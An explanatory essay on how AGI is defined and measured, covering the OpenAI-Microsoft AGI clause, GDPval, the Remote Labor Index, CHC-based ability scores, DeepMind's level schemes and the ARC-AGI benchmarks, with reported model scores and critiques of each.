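The agreement changed again within six months. On February 27, 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. They did not state the definition. On April 27 they announced an amendment that removed AGI from the main commercial terms.

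| Term | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Access to OpenAI's models through its API (the interface that other software uses) | Only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, until AGI | On any cloud, though OpenAI's products normally launch first on Azure |
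| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI | Compute thresholds apply before AGI is declared | Not mentioned |

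The amendment also ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate reason for the talks was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach the existing contract.

The April announcement, which OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) each published, never mentions AGI. It comes closest in stating that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped the clause, and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty".

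According to the companies' statements, a declaration of AGI would no longer affect Microsoft's licence to models and products or the money OpenAI pays it. It is unclear from those statements whether AGI still matters to research methods or the compute thresholds. OpenAI said it was winding down transfers of its most advanced research, apart from what Microsoft needs to sell products, so the research term may now matter little. The clause has probably been removed completely, but the evidence is press reporting rather than an explicit statement by either company.

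On July 28, Malik (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies had revised their partnership "again". The April amendment already included the change Malik described, the end of Microsoft's exclusive access, so the article may not refer to a new agreement.

The definition remains, though it has lost its main commercial use. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published the day before the April amendment, repeats that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but does not define AGI. The Charter also promises that if another project that shares OpenAI's concern for safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and estimating that chance requires deciding what would count as success.

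### Two attempts to measure valuable work

OpenAI published its own test of economically valuable tasks, GDPval, in autumn 2025. Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. They focused on work done mainly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a request, any necessary files and an expert's finished product, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other experts from the same occupation compared an AI's product with the human expert's, without knowing which was which.

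In the first results, which covered 220 of the tasks, graders rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for its GPT-5.2.

The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gave a very different impression. It tested AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animated videos and small computer games. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept each AI product as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system, an AI agent called Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Common failures included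 damaged files, unfinished work and poor quality.

These scores all date from 2025, so they are a weak guide to what current systems can do. The gap between the GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores is more informative, because the two tests appeared within weeks of each other. Part of the gap arises because the Remote Labor Index has many more projects in video, sound and 3D design, where the systems of the time were weak. Its projects were also longer on average than GDPval's tasks, which typically took an expert about seven hours. A single percentage for "economically valuable work" therefore depends heavily on which work the designers sample.

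### Why good task results may not add up to a job

Both tests give the system a fully specified task. In most jobs, someone first has to find out what the client needs, locate the relevant files and notice any errors in them. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval's requests, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out what was missing. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* points out that people also decide which tasks matter and when to abandon one.

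Checking the work also takes time. Suppose a report takes a worker four hours to write, and checking an AI's draft takes one. If half the drafts are usable and the worker rewrites the rest from scratch, the average report takes three hours, which saves a quarter of the time. If a quarter of the drafts are usable, the average is four hours and the AI saves no time. A system can therefore do well on a test of separate tasks and still be far from "highly autonomous" in a job where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

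AI could still automate whole jobs. Developers can give a system access to a company's files and let it ask questions, and an employer can reorganise a job around what the system does well. But to find out whether the system can do the job, the employer would have to let it work for weeks under ordinary supervision and compare its results with an employee's.

### A target that moves

The main objection to an economic definition is that automation changes which work is valuable. When a machine does a task cheaply, the price of the task usually falls and people move to work that the machine can't do. Farming was once most of the work in most countries, but machines now do much of it, and the people who would have done it have other jobs. If "most economically valuable work" always means whatever work earns most of the wages at the time, the standard could keep shifting to work that AI can't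 do, even as AI improves. Goldfeder and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they object to an ever-growing set of tasks.

One natural way to keep the definition from shifting is to use a fixed list of occupations. Someone could take the occupations of 2025, weight them by the wages they paid that year, and measure what share a system can do. GDPval's 44 occupations are a partial list of this kind. With a fixed list, two people who disagreed about AGI could at least agree on a score.

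However, developers can train their systems on the work in a fixed list, and a system could master all of it without being able to learn an occupation that appears later. Nilsson wanted machines that people could teach new jobs. Testing a system on a list from 2025 wouldn't show an employer in 2035 whether it could learn the jobs of that year.

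## Scoring AI on ten human cognitive abilities

Another way to define AGI is by the mental abilities people use in any job, old or new. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility means having the full range of abilities, and proficiency means being good at each. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, has more than 30 co-authors on the paper, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

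Their standard is one educated person, not the combined knowledge of all educated people. It leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how. They don't offer it as a way to predict automation, and they reject profit as a test of generality.

The standard is based on people because they are the only existing example of general intelligence, and because psychologists have spent decades developing tests that isolate its separate abilities. A system's strengths can mask its weaknesses on an ordinary benchmark, but it is harder to mask a weakness on a test of a single ability. These are good reasons to start with people, but they don't show that a different kind of mind would need the same abilities.

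### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits are usually also good at repeating lists of words, but no better than others at picturing shapes, the method groups the two list tests together as signs of one underlying ability.

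The theory has three levels. The first is g, the general factor. The second consists of broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallized knowledge, which they build up by learning. The third consists of dozens of narrow abilities, with several under each broad one. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have followed the theory since around 2000, whether or not their designers acknowledge it. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, is a co-author of the paper. The paper cites psychologists who criticize the theory but does not address their criticisms.

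Factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ, a limitation that matters more when testing machines than when testing people. Nearly every adult knows what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, so a psychologist couldn't use a question about it to distinguish between adults, but a machine might get it wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues include common-sense questions like this one anyway. But a list of abilities based on differences between people could still omit something that all adults can do and some machines can't.

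### From ten abilities to one score

Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57%.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
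| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
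| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Multiply three numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |

The ten points for each ability are divided among narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, four points go to induction (finding the rule behind some examples), two to deduction, two to working out what other people know or believe, one to planning and one to adaptation. The example for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which clinicians use to assess mental flexibility. The person taking it sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each choice was right. After a run of correct choices, the rule changes without warning.

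"A Definition of AGI" describes what a system must be able to do rather than supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can choose suitable questions and grade the answers by hand. The paper recommends rewording the questions or using similar new ones to check whether a system has memorised the answers. This makes it harder for a developer to train a system to pass, but two careful graders could give the same system different scores.

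The points for each skill are also open to dispute. Moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately is worth one point, the same as planning, even though the authors say they do not measure motor skills. They accept that other weights would be reasonable, but chose equal ones to emphasise breadth.

In the paper, 100% represents someone "highly proficient" in every area tested, which is more than a college degree implies. A lawyer who has forgotten calculus would lose points, so a score of 57% does not mean 57% of what a typical educated adult could do.

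### The jagged profile

GPT-5's profile is jagged, meaning that it is very strong in some abilities and weak in others that people find no harder. It got full marks in mathematics but none in visual reasoning, which includes telling whether two shapes are the same after one has been turned. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the models do best where they can draw on vast amounts of training data.

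GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, partly because it was better at reasoning and partly because it could attempt more kinds of task. Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning accounted for 13 of those points. Another 12 came from skills that involve images or sound, on which GPT-4 had scored zero.

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which requires a system to keep new information after a conversation ends. The paper's examples are recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday and following a new balance-sheet format discussed earlier in the week. Because a model's weights stay the same while people use it, it normally starts each conversation without what it learned in the last one. The paper compares this to amnesia.

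Long-term memory retrieval is a separate ability, and both models scored four out of ten for it. They could quickly produce ideas from their training, but they often invented facts, so they lost all four points for accuracy. The paper's test questions include one about how Napoleon won a campaign in South Africa, where he never fought.

Users can partly make up for an AI system's weak memory by putting old material back into the context window or by letting the system search a database. "A Definition of AGI" calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they hide the weakness, use a lot of computing and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. It is still an open question whether a long enough context window could replace memory. The paper suggests adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience.

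These scores are for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, so they don't show how today's systems would do. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still had scores for only these two models.

### Why the choice of average matters

Suppose a system has perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. The arithmetic mean of its scores is 90%, but the geometric mean is zero because it is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would still be badly impaired, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores beside the total.

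Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets strengths compensate for weaknesses, whereas human abilities depend on one another. People need working memory to reason, for example. Fourati proposes a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is the score on one ability, from 0 to 1, and p controls how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises weak scores even more. For two abilities scored at 100% and 25%, these means would be 62.5%, 50% and 40%. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1.

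| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published 57%. GPT-5's profile includes a zero, so its geometric mean should be zero, but Fourati reports 16%. This is because Fourati replaces any zero with one millionth to avoid dividing by zero in the harmonic mean. With that substitution, even a system with nine perfect scores and one zero has a geometric mean of about 25%. Using one thousandth, also a negligible level of ability, would have given GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 31% and a coherence score of about 29%.

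The coherence score also rises sharply when a system first gains some of a missing ability. Fourati imagines a model that scores 30% for memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its coherence score would be about 55%, more than double GPT-5's. Some memory is much more useful than none, but nobody has shown that it would bring a system that much closer to general intelligence.

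Fourati supports the lower figure by noting that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the reasoning puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a range closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by coincidence.

Each of these averages reaches 100% only when every ability does, so the choice of average doesn't change what counts as AGI under this definition, only how far from AGI a system seems to be. The ten separate scores show what GPT-5 lacked more clearly than any average does.

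### Performance and breadth in "Levels of AGI"

In an earlier Google DeepMind paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid a single number by grading how well a system performs separately from whether it is narrow or general. "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. One of the scheme's principles, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is to judge a system by what it could do rather than by what people have deployed it to do.

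Under this scheme, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a narrow Virtuoso, while ChatGPT was general but only Emerging. The scheme can therefore describe a system that excels at one thing and another that is mediocre at many without ranking either higher overall.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, consider the scheme a valuable start, but argue that generality comes in degrees and that two categories are too few. They propose six levels:

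- G.0: no ability in any domain.
- G.1: one task. AlphaGo is their example.
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as those a Waymo self-driving car handles.
- G.3: several domains that need different abilities, as with the 2022 version of ChatGPT.
- G.4: most domains of human cognitive work.
- G.5: all of them.

The extra levels help classify systems such as self-driving cars, which do much more than play one game but can't write a letter. However, the levels are still broad. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3 along with the older ChatGPT, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer. They record its advantages under other headings, such as autonomy. A system's level also depends on how someone divides human work into domains, since mathematics could count as one domain or ten.

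Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so a system's breadth also depends on how high the target is. Suppose a system can do 90 out of 100 tasks as well as an unskilled person, but only 40 as well as the median skilled adult. If "general" means able to do most tasks, the system is general by the first standard but not by the second.

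The word "most" creates another difference from the definition Hendrycks and colleagues use. A system with no lasting memory could be a Competent general AI if most of the chosen tasks didn't need memory, but it could never score 100% on the ten abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that nobody has set up a procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

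### DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

In March 2026 a DeepMind team proposed its own list of ten abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The team argues that earlier attempts to measure this progress did not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare AI with people robustly enough. Eight of the abilities are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. The other two abilities, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

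DeepMind's list overlaps with the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, but it has no separate heading for mathematics or speed. It includes mathematical knowledge under memory, and the team recommends measuring speed across all the abilities. It also has separate headings for attention and metacognition, which Hendrycks and colleagues don't list as broad abilities. Both groups started from research on human cognition but divided cognition differently, which is a reason not to treat either list as final. Burnell and colleagues call theirs a starting point and expect AI to have some abilities that people lack.

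In their procedure, testers first give the system many private tasks of varying format and difficulty that an outside party has checked. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the system beats on each ability.

Comparing AI with real people fixes the problem of the lawyer who has forgotten calculus, because the standard becomes what people in the sample can do. But it isn't obvious which percentile a system should have to reach. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system scoring above the median on all ten abilities would probably do well in many real situations. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would meet that standard. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every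 pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in eleven would meet it. Most people therefore fall below the median on some abilities, and this isn't taken to mean that they lack general intelligence.

Burnell and colleagues also want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and because people use the parts together. A system that saves notes and looks them up the next day might then pass a memory test that its underlying model would fail, though Hendrycks and colleagues might call this a contortion. Burnell and colleagues recognise that a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet during the test, so they say the human participants should, at the very least, have the same tools.

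The paper profiles three hypothetical systems, so it does not show how close any real system is to AGI. The team also considers existing benchmarks inadequate for many of the ten abilities. To help fill the gaps, Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a $200,000 competition to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with winners due to be announced on June 1.

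### Do human tests mean the same thing for a model?

Reddy (2025) argues in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* that applying CHC theory to language models is a category error. People can hold only a few items in mind and gradually forget what they learn, whereas a language model can work with everything in its context window at once. Reddy concludes that tests designed around human limits can't measure a system that doesn't share them.

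To show this, Reddy tested models on four CHC abilities and graded each answer in two ways. One method gave credit only for an exact match with the expected answer. The other used an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4 for most of the models, to decide whether the answer contained the right idea. The two sets of grades correlated at just 0.175 across 1,800 answers, although the models' estimated IQs ranged from 85 to 121.

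The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion. If a question asks for the capital of France and a model replies with a sentence about Paris, an exact-match program marks it wrong, as it would a person who answered in a sentence. A mismatch between the two methods is therefore evidence against using exact matching to grade long answers, not against testing models for knowledge.

The results also contradict one another. Reddy's abstract gives exact-match accuracy on learned knowledge as close to zero, then in the next sentence as 100% for every model. The results table gives 100%, although the Paris example in the same paper would score zero. The most likely explanation is a grading fault, but Reddy treats the uniform scores as proof that the human framework has failed, and calculates that eight models had about one chance in 10^120 of all getting perfect scores. That calculation assumes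 the models were guessing at random, which they would not do if they knew the answers. Reddy also says the paper covers nine models, but lists one twice and reports results for eight.

A more modest version of the objection has better evidence. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted three human tests for language models, including the card-sorting test, and also gave them to small groups of people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before. A good player remembers which boxes are no longer worth opening. Because a model keeps no memory between turns, the researchers gave it a record of all its earlier moves.

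The 11 human participants scored 0.90 out of 1 without such a record and 0.98 with one, so their main difficulty was remembering. Several models scored close to zero on the hardest picture version even with the full record. When the researchers added a text description to the pictures, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information. GPT-5's lower score mostly reflected trouble using information in pictures, rather than the poor memory that a low score would suggest in a person.

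The format also affected scores on abstract puzzles in which the player completes a pattern. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 scored 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56%. When they had to write their own answers to the same puzzles, GPT-5 scored 60.5% and Claude scored 38.5%. Using only one format would have given a misleading comparison of the two models.

Haznitrama and colleagues also found that the best models matched or exceeded people on the text version of the card-sorting test. Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 no points for adaptation, an ability they illustrated with card sorting. The tests differed in their details, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but they show that a score of zero can depend on how the test is run.

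A human test can show whether a model can do a particular task, but the score may not have the same wider meaning as it does for a person. Psychologists know what many test scores predict about people because they have followed up the test-takers. Researchers would need new follow-up studies for AI, for example to check whether systems that do well at card sorting also cope better when a client changes the instructions halfway through a job. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the links between their ten abilities and practical performance still need this kind of study.

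## ARC-AGI and the efficiency of learning new tasks

A profile of abilities records what a system can do but not how it gained those abilities. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then at Google, argued that this matters because a developer can give a system skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. A chess programmer can write rules for judging positions, and a company can train a system on so many examples that nearly every new case resembles one it has already seen. Either way, the system may excel at its task but be unable to do anything else, and much of the intelligence involved was the developer's.

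Chollet proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, meaning how well a system turns limited experience and built-in knowledge into new skills. Suppose two people end up equally good at a card game, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand. A test of their play would show no difference. Most of us would still think the faster learner had shown more intelligence, unless she already knew a similar game.

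### Chollet's formula in words

Besides skill itself, the formula has four ingredients.

- Scope is the set of tasks that the measure covers. Chollet accepted the no free lunch theorem, so he held that any claim about intelligence has to name its scope.
- Priors are whatever part of the solution the system has before it starts learning.
- Experience is the useful new information the system receives while learning. An example that tells it nothing new adds nothing.
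- Generalisation difficulty is how much the final test demands beyond what the training examples show. If the simplest method that fits the examples also passes the test, the difficulty is zero.

For each task, the measure comes to roughly this:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet averages the result over the different courses of training a system might receive, and then over the tasks in the scope, giving more weight to tasks that matter more. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.5. The formula multiplies the quicker learner's skill by 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2), or 2, and the slower learner's by 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5), or 1.

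Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, so his measure, like Legg and Hutter's, cannot be calculated exactly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence reduces to it. A patient, for example, cares about how well a surgeon operates and very little about how many operations it took her to learn. Chollet's measure is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a system will cope with something new.

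### Working through a puzzle

To test this ability, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. The puzzle below is a small version of one in his paper. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty one.

```
              Input          Output

Example 1     . . . . .      . . . . .
              R . . . B      . . . R B
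              . . . . .      . . . . .

Example 2     . R .          . . .
              . . .          . . .
              . . .          . R .
              . B .          . B .

Test          . . . . .      ?
              . B . . R
              . . . . .
```

From the first example alone, the rule could be "move red three cells to the right". But in the second example red moves two cells down, so the rule can't fix the distance or the direction. At least two rules still fit. Red might move towards blue until they touch, or it might move towards blue until it is one cell from the edge of the grid. In the test, the edge rule would put red on top of blue. Most people never consider this rule, because they see the cells as solid objects that stop when they meet. They put red immediately to the right of blue, which is the intended answer.

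The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple counting and basic geometry. Children usually have this knowledge by four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The grids have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours, and each puzzle typically gives three examples. The solver gets two attempts and must get every cell right. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles used for official scoring got 97% and 98%.

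Each puzzle has its own rule, and the designers keep the official puzzles private so that nobody can prepare for them. If that works, solvers start with similar priors and get little experience, and the share of puzzles they solve can be used in place of the formula. But the score is not reduced for what a system learned beforehand from the internet or similar puzzles. Chollet also admitted that he had not quantified each puzzle's generalisation difficulty, and that nobody had yet studied whether people's ARC scores predict how well they do at anything else.

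### How o3 solved the original puzzles

For five years, larger language models scored little better on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet set up with Mike Knoop to run the benchmark and its competitions, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Much cruder programs did better. The winner of the 2020 competition solved about 20% of the tasks by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

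During the 2024 competition, the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%, short of the 85% target. Several leading entries used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights using a puzzle's examples before the model answers. That December, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) still called ARC-AGI-1 the most important unsolved AI benchmark.

Later the same month, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles (which ARC Prize doesn't publish but must send to companies' servers to test their models). With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize later estimated that the two runs cost about $27 and $4,560 per puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 it had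 paid people.

Chollet had believed that language models only retrieved and applied memorised patterns, so they could not adapt to anything truly new. He now called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and said it could adapt to tasks it had never met. OpenAI had not explained how the system worked. Chollet guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, using another model to identify the promising ones. He still did not think it was AGI, partly because it failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

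There are two reasons for caution. First, OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version that hadn't been trained on them for comparison. Those puzzles are meant to teach the format, so using them broke no rule, but nobody knows how much they helped. Second, o3 used a lot of computing power. This explains less of the result than one might expect from the $4,560 cost, since the extra computing added only 12 points to a score that was already far above GPT-4o's.

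ARC-AGI-1 was also a weaker test than it had seemed. ARC Prize reported that a large group of competition programs that used little computing power could together solve 81% of the private puzzles, and it conceded elsewhere that many of the puzzles carried little information about general intelligence. A later entry, CompressARC, scored 20% with only 76,000 adjustable numbers and no earlier training. It starts afresh on each puzzle and looks for the shortest description of the examples. By Chollet's formula that is impressively efficient learning, but CompressARC can do nothing except ARC puzzles. o3's result is good evidence that reasoning models had gained something GPT-4o lacked, but much weaker evidence about how widely they could use it.

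### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the original and assumes the same core knowledge. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists its aims as removing puzzles that almost trivial methods could solve, collecting better data on human performance, and spreading scores widely enough to distinguish between systems. The new puzzles require several steps, or several rules applied in order. For example, a solver might have to notice that the number of holes in a shape determines which colour to paint it. People take about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the original puzzles.

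ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. It bases its statement that people can solve 100% of the puzzles on this selection. The statement doesn't mean that a typical person would get them all right.

AI systems scored about 3% at first. The winner of the 2025 competition used test-time training and many artificial puzzles to reach 24% on the private puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq then added software that repeatedly checked and revised the same model's answers, and the score rose to 54% at $31 per puzzle. By summer 2026, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both sets of puzzles. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called its cost per task negligible.

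Poetiq's result fits the view that developers were buying scores with computation, since 23 more points cost 38 times as much. GPT-5.6's result does not, at least for the cost of answering. It is harder to judge the cost of training, because companies rarely say how much they spend on it or what material they use.

ARC Prize itself found the evidence that models had trained on the format. Its test program sends each puzzle to the model as a grid of numbers, without specifying which colour each number stands for. Yet in its reasoning on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the code ARC uses. Chollet and colleagues infer in their 2026 report that the model had seen a lot of ARC material. Developers can easily produce more by having a model invent and attempt puzzles, checking the answers with a program, and training the model on the reasoning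 that worked, millions of times over. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had done this on purpose, or how much it had raised the scores.

The two explanations are compatible. This kind of training can only start if the model can already solve some puzzles it hasn't seen, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models without a reasoning stage still did badly on even the original puzzles in March 2026. So the models had probably both gained some real ability to reason and become very familiar with this type of puzzle. In Chollet's formula, the practice would count as experience and reduce the credit for each correct answer, but the leaderboard percentage doesn't account for it.

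Chollet and colleagues go further and say that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject, whereas human reasoning does not. The claim about people is too strong. In the Wason selection task, a psychological experiment, people must choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most get it wrong when the rule is about letters and numbers, but many more get it right when a rule with the same logic is about who is old enough to drink beer. People and models may therefore differ only in how much their reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject.

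### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

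The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions, a model that uses 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that uses 50 gets 4%. The official test stops a model after about five times as many actions as a person needs. Later levels also count for more. In a game of five levels, a model that finished only the first three, taking twice as many actions as people each time, would score (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 ÷ 15, or 10%. A model can therefore get a low score despite a fair amount of partial success.

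Ten members of the public tried each game, with a median time of 7.4 minutes per attempt. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, though for many games six or more did. If only two in ten had finished each game, the average tester would have finished 20% of the games, and ARC Prize could still have said that people can solve 100%. The human number in the formula is the median among those who completed the level, so it also excludes everyone who did not finish it.

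| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Find the rule behind a few grids | The same, with several steps or rules | Learn and win a game without instructions |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds per puzzle | 5 minutes per puzzle | 7.4 minutes per attempt at a game |
| Early AI scores | 20% (2020 competition), 0% (GPT-3) | About 3% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
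| Later AI scores | 75.7% and 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) | Above 90% (GPT-5.6, summer 2026) | About 30% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.50%. Testing one model on the full set cost tens of thousands of dollars, while ARC Prize had paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 scored about 20 times as high as GPT-5.5, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. In July, ARC Prize recorded about 30% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI replied in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that GPT-5.6 had done badly partly because the test discarded its earlier reasoning.

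The games also require exploration and a long memory of past moves, so a model could reason well about the grid puzzles and still fail at the games. The launch scores therefore don't prove that earlier success on the puzzles reflected little reasoning ability. Difficulty with vision may also have lowered the scores. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games written to imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro took an average of 29 steps per level on these, compared with 47 for people. The same model had scored 0.40% on the original benchmark, so the change is large, although the text copies weren't exact, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, and the public games are easier than the private ones.

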